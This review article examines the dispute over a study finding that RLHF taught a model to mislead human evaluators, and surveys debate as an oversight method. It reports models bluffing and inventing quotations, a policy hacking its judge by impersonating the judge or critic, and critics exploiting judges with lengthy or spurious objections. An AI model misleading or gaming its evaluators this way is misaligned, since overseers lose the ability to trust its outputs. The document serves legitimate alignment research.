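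Wen and colleagues' defence of cutting the policy's input is weaker. They say that truncation is common in popular reinforcement learning software, including the library they used, and that it may still affect many companies even if leading laboratories can use longer inputs. That may be true, but it makes truncation a common limitation, while the rest of their reply defends a deliberate simulation of weak supervision. Raters' lack of time does not justify withholding most of the story from the model. Supervision is usually hard because the model knows more than the person checking it, but in this reading task the evaluators had ten times as much of the story as the model did.

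Wen and colleagues stand by their claim of unintended sophistry. They call intentionality a spectrum and accept that people may reasonably disagree about where to draw the line. They also think it worth studying how details such as truncation affect whether a model ends up deceiving people.

### Did the paper disclose these choices?

Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these parts of the setup, and they take the omission as a sign that the choices were bugs. Wen and colleagues may disclose one of them in an appendix table, which lists the inputs for each training stage. For the task-specific reward model, it lists the question, the answer options, and the answer with its argument, but not the passage. Read literally, this means the reward model was not given the story.

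But the same table lists no passage for the policy either, and according to the critics' reading of the code, the policy did receive the start of one. The entries are therefore probably shorthand, and a reader could easily have assumed that "question" included the text it was about. The table does not mention that the code shortened the stories, and the main text describes the training as a "standard RLHF pipeline". The critics found the problem in the code, which Wen and colleagues had published, but people who read only the paper had little chance of noticing it.

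A reader's comment under Chandna and colleagues' LessWrong post takes up this point. It apparently dates from 2026, since the commenter mentions using the model Fable 5 to look for further bugs. The commenter lists papers that cite the study as a natural example of misalignment and says that neither they nor the researchers who wrote those papers had understood it as a model organism. The commenter thinks the finding now amounts only to the claim that a faulty implementation of RLHF might produce a misleading model. They also suspect that the study's authors are unwilling to admit a mistake, which is harder to judge from outside. Fable 5 found the truncated inputs and a few possible errors in the reinforcement learning code, but the commenter had not checked these.

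The complaint about how people cite the study has some merit. Wen and colleagues use four tests to distinguish their work from earlier studies, and one is whether the reward was ordinary. Anyone who relied on that comparison needed to know that the reward model had no access to the story, even if every choice in the setup was deliberate.

### Which claims are affected

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) sets out standards of evidence for research on deception and similar behaviour in AI systems. Fluri was one of the paper's supervisors. Its distinctions are useful here, though it does not discuss this dispute. Gupta and colleagues separate evidence about what a model does from evidence about the effects of that behaviour, including on people, and evidence about its cause. They suggest that a study could define deception as systematically producing outputs that make an evaluator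 less accurate, without any claim about intent.

Wen and colleagues' human study measured almost exactly that, and the critique doesn't invalidate the measurement. The truncated stories may explain why the policy learned to bluff, but its bluffs still worked on the people in the study.

Showing that ordinary RLHF causes the effect requires different evidence. Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to vary their design choices and to rule out simpler explanations for outputs that look deceptive, such as gaps in what the model knows. A policy given only a tenth of a story lacks most of the information in it. The critics' reruns do not fully meet this standard either, because they changed the model, the prompts and several training settings at the same time.

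The size of the effect is also in doubt. The false positive rate rose 24 points on the reading task, where the policy could rarely have known the answer. The 18-point rise on the programming task is less open to question, since most of the problems were intact and even the critics doubt that truncation explains it. But that run used two automatic tests instead of human feedback. The study therefore has no run that used both a reward learned from people and reasonably complete inputs, the combination that would best represent normal practice.

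One could still defend the reading result as a study of what RLHF does when the model doesn't know the answer and the rater can't check it. Developers surely train on some questions like that, for instance about obscure facts. Neither side has measured what share of a normal training set these questions make up, or tested whether a model that gets most of its reward from answerable questions would still learn to bluff on the others.

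The critics did not repeat the human study, rerun the task-specific reward model or retrain the programming policy. They expect the task-specific setup to have the same problem because its reward model was never given the story, even during training. This inference is reasonable but untested. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a correction to the paper or a repeat of the human study with complete stories.

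## What the finding means for debate and other oversight methods

If people approve convincing errors, an obvious remedy is to give them help. Wen and colleagues list four ways another model could help: splitting a task into smaller parts (task decomposition), writing test cases, pointing out flaws (critique) and arguing the other side (debate). They complain that researchers had rarely tried these methods on subtle, misleading errors, and name a 2022 study of critiques by Saunders and co-authors as the exception. This gap matters because a method that helps people catch careless mistakes may do little against mistakes that training has made convincing.

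### One advocate or two

In debate, two models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between the answers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models, hoping that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. The experimenters assign the answer, which is wrong half the time. Michael calls consultancy the "stand in for RLHF", because the judge hears only from the model under evaluation.

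Wen and colleagues' reading task looks a lot like consultancy. The policy argued for one answer, nobody argued against it, and the reward model scored the argument without access to the passage. The task differs from consultancy in that the policy chose its own answer and the human evaluators could search the passage.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate and consultancy on questions from the same dataset, QuALITY. Wen and colleagues cite the study and used its human judgements for their task-specific reward model. The debaters and consultants could read the story, but the judges could not. Over three rounds, the models could quote from the story, and a tool marked quotations as verified only if they matched the text. Transcripts had the same 900-word limit under both methods, so debate did not simply give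 judges more to read.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the arguments more persuasive by sampling up to 16 and keeping the one that a preference model, which had no access to the story either, rated most likely to convince the judge. In tests with a language model as the judge, its accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive but rose as debaters did, because the debater with the correct answer gained more from the selection. The consultancy result resembles what Wen and colleagues later found with RLHF and human evaluators.

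Khan and colleagues' judges had two protections that Wen and colleagues' reward models lacked. The quotation tool would have exposed invented evidence. It would not have caught selective quotation, but an opponent who had read the story could have answered that, for instance by quoting a passage that shows the Belphins are robots. Nobody has tried these protections on Wen and colleagues' outputs, though, and Khan and colleagues only selected among arguments, which is weaker optimisation than reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues' result is therefore a reason not to rely on unaided approval, but it doesn't show that debate would have caught the errors.

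*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is the nearest test for programs. It cites "Wen et al., 2024", presumably the same study, on the unreliability of machine-generated labels. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The judges were language models that could see the problem and the proposed answer, much as Wen and colleagues' evaluators could see the code. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, adding the critic lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 points compared with consultancy. On programs, the critic could offer an input that made the code fail, the kind of input Wen and colleagues' evaluators had trouble finding.

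In the other two pairings, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and debate had no effect. The judges in those pairings also checked much less for themselves once they had a critic's opinion to summarise. So a critic helps if it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge verifies what it says. Elasky and colleagues did not train their proposers to win the judge's approval, so the wrong answers were not the kind Wen and colleagues want people to test.

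### Training against a critic

Kenton and colleagues, who cite the finding, did apply that pressure. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training. In the baseline, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct. The policy's reward, r, was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic, which wrote an objection before the vote and received 1 − r. The researchers used known answers only to measure the results.

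Without a critic, the policy soon learned to win approval by exploiting the judge's errors, a behavior called judge hacking. It adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. It also inserted comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic. About 30% of the way through training, this impersonation appeared in roughly 90% of its solutions. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell.

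With a critic, the judge's verdicts continued to track correctness for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% for the baseline. A policy that Kenton and colleagues rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

The two-point gain is small, but comparing peak accuracies makes the baseline look better than it would in practice. A developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and would probably train past that point. Under debate, accuracy stayed near its peak, which Kenton and colleagues consider the more useful result.

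It is less clear how much of this applies to models misleading people. A solution that pretends to be the judge would probably fool few human readers, so some of the hacking that debate prevented was the older kind, which raises only an automatic score. The authoritative tone and the skipped steps are closer to what Wen and colleagues saw. When Kenton and colleagues also showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, as developers usually do when collecting human preferences, the policy hacked the judge even faster than in the baseline.

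Adding a critic also adds a second model that gains from misleading the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance, but they leave the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

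Instructions to be honest didn't restrain the critic either. The default prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded when the solution lost, and late in training it rarely confirmed them. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words, the critic routinely invented quotations, as Wen and colleagues' policy had done, and the judge was easily swayed. When the policy could reply, its accuracy returned almost to the level it had reached with the stronger judge.

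Kenton and colleagues compare their result with concurrent debate training on an easier set of mathematics problems. The policy's accuracy also rose there, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. They suspect the task explains the difference, because the other team's policy could already solve most of its problems before training. A spurious objection leads the judge to reject correct work, the opposite of the error that Wen and colleagues measured. Elasky and colleagues consider this less harmful for training because it only withholds a reward, whereas accepting a wrong answer reinforces bad reasoning.

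### Human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people. It does not cite Wen and colleagues, but it uses consultancy to simulate the supervision that RLHF provides. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, such as nuclear fusion or 3D-printed organs, before and after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. The participants weren't experts, but the experimenters hid no source text from them.

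Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after, but made people more confident. Wen and colleagues were worried about this same combination of misplaced confidence and no gain in accuracy.

The benefit of debate is less certain than these figures suggest. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its improvement may reflect an unlucky start. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference between the two final scores has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

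Results were mixed when language models acted as judges. When Carro and colleagues gave them no prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The stronger models already knew most of the facts. These results suggest that debate's success with human judges may not transfer to the faster, cheaper AI judges that some hope will replace them.

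None of Carro and colleagues' debaters had learned to exploit the judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) came closer by giving one side an unfair advantage. They cite Wen and colleagues only in passing, on the growing persuasiveness of language models. In their debates, two models accused different suspects in a detective story, and 369 people each read one debate and named the culprit. In most of the debates, one side tried to exploit a known weakness in human judgement by anchoring the reader on early information, using fallacious reasoning, using jargon or writing at length.

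Using a tactic raised a side's chance of being chosen by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). That average combines debates in which the tactic supported the true accusation with debates in which it supported the false one. All four tactics had effects in the same direction, but none was statistically significant on its own. The average also comes from pre-screened debates, because Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated version only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it.

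Only 30% of participants identified the manipulated side, and those who did chose it less often than the others (48% against 63%). Participants were also much more accurate when the truthful side spoke first (63% against 41%). That difference is hard to interpret because there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the stories in which the truthful side spoke first may just have been easier.

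In Wen and colleagues' terms, this is intended sophistry, because Liu and colleagues told the models which tactics to use. Their study shows that an opponent's reply does not fully protect a human judge from rhetoric. It did not examine whether debate training would discover such tactics, or better ones, by itself. Kenton and colleagues' long-winded critic suggests that debate training could, at least against an AI judge.

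### When the judge's errors are systematic

The theory of debate takes this problem into account. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. In the paper's version of debate, the debaters repeatedly narrow the dispute to a smaller sub-question, and a model that simulates human judgement decides only the last one.

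The argument needs three main assumptions. The models must not hold back good moves during training. Debaters must not be able to win with arguments whose flaws are too hard for either of them to find. And the human input must be good, meaning that the judgements reward correct answers reliably enough. Systematic errors threaten the third assumption because training rewards the same mistake every time, whereas random errors average out over many rounds. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts to secure. They list "Wen et al., 2024", presumably the RLHF study, among works on reward misspecification, where an objective fails to capture what developers want.

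One proposal is to check human judgement in trial debates on subjects where the answers are known. Wen and colleagues' results imply that this check has to use outputs from a model that has already trained against the judge. Their evaluators accepted many more wrong answers after RLHF than before, so a test before training would have greatly overestimated their reliability afterward.

In a post that doesn't mention Wen and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute, where Buhl and her co-authors work, tries to build a tolerance for error into the debate itself. The post treats human judgement as a function H that takes a question and returns an answer, with some randomness, and assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob may also overwrite the human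 answers to any set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ.

If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on any small group of human answers that might be mistaken. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, she can win exactly when such an argument exists. The post's conclusions about realistic debaters are more tentative.

Choosing μ is difficult. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet. Skilled debaters could steer every dispute to a final sub-question of the kind found in that 1%. The judge would then be wrong every time, even though people still answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly. Wen and colleagues observed a milder version of this. The trained model's outputs had moved towards the kind that people misjudge, while the evaluators' skills had not declined.

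A reader of the post also objected that nobody can measure ε on questions whose answers are unknown. One reply was to have larger teams of experts spend longer on a sample of questions, which helps estimate ε if μ is known. Another was to raise ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lower it a little. The second approach gives a workable setting, but it bases ε on how much error the protocol can tolerate rather than on how often people are wrong.

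### Automated research, and training without human labels

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI systems that do safety research. It argues that optimising these systems for reviewers' approval concentrates their remaining mistakes where reviewers miss them. Fewer visible errors in a paper would then be weaker evidence of sound work than before. Wen and colleagues' programming task gives this some small-scale support, because the trained model's wrong programs contained fewer of the bugs that evaluators looked for first.

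*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a later paper by Wen and others, takes human judgement out of the training signal. The method starts with unlabelled examples, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and has the model search for labels that fit together. Labels fit together well when the model can predict each one from all the others and no two contradict each other, as they would if two different answers to the same problem were both marked correct. The model then trains on these labels.

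On tests of mathematical correctness and common misconceptions, this method worked about as well as training on the true labels. On judging which of two responses is more helpful, it beat training on crowd workers' labels. It doesn't use raters' approval, so the model has no rater to learn to persuade. But the method can only bring out concepts the model has already learned well, and a consistent misconception could pass its test as easily as the truth. It also can't supply missing facts, so it would have been little use to a policy that was given only the first tenth of a story.
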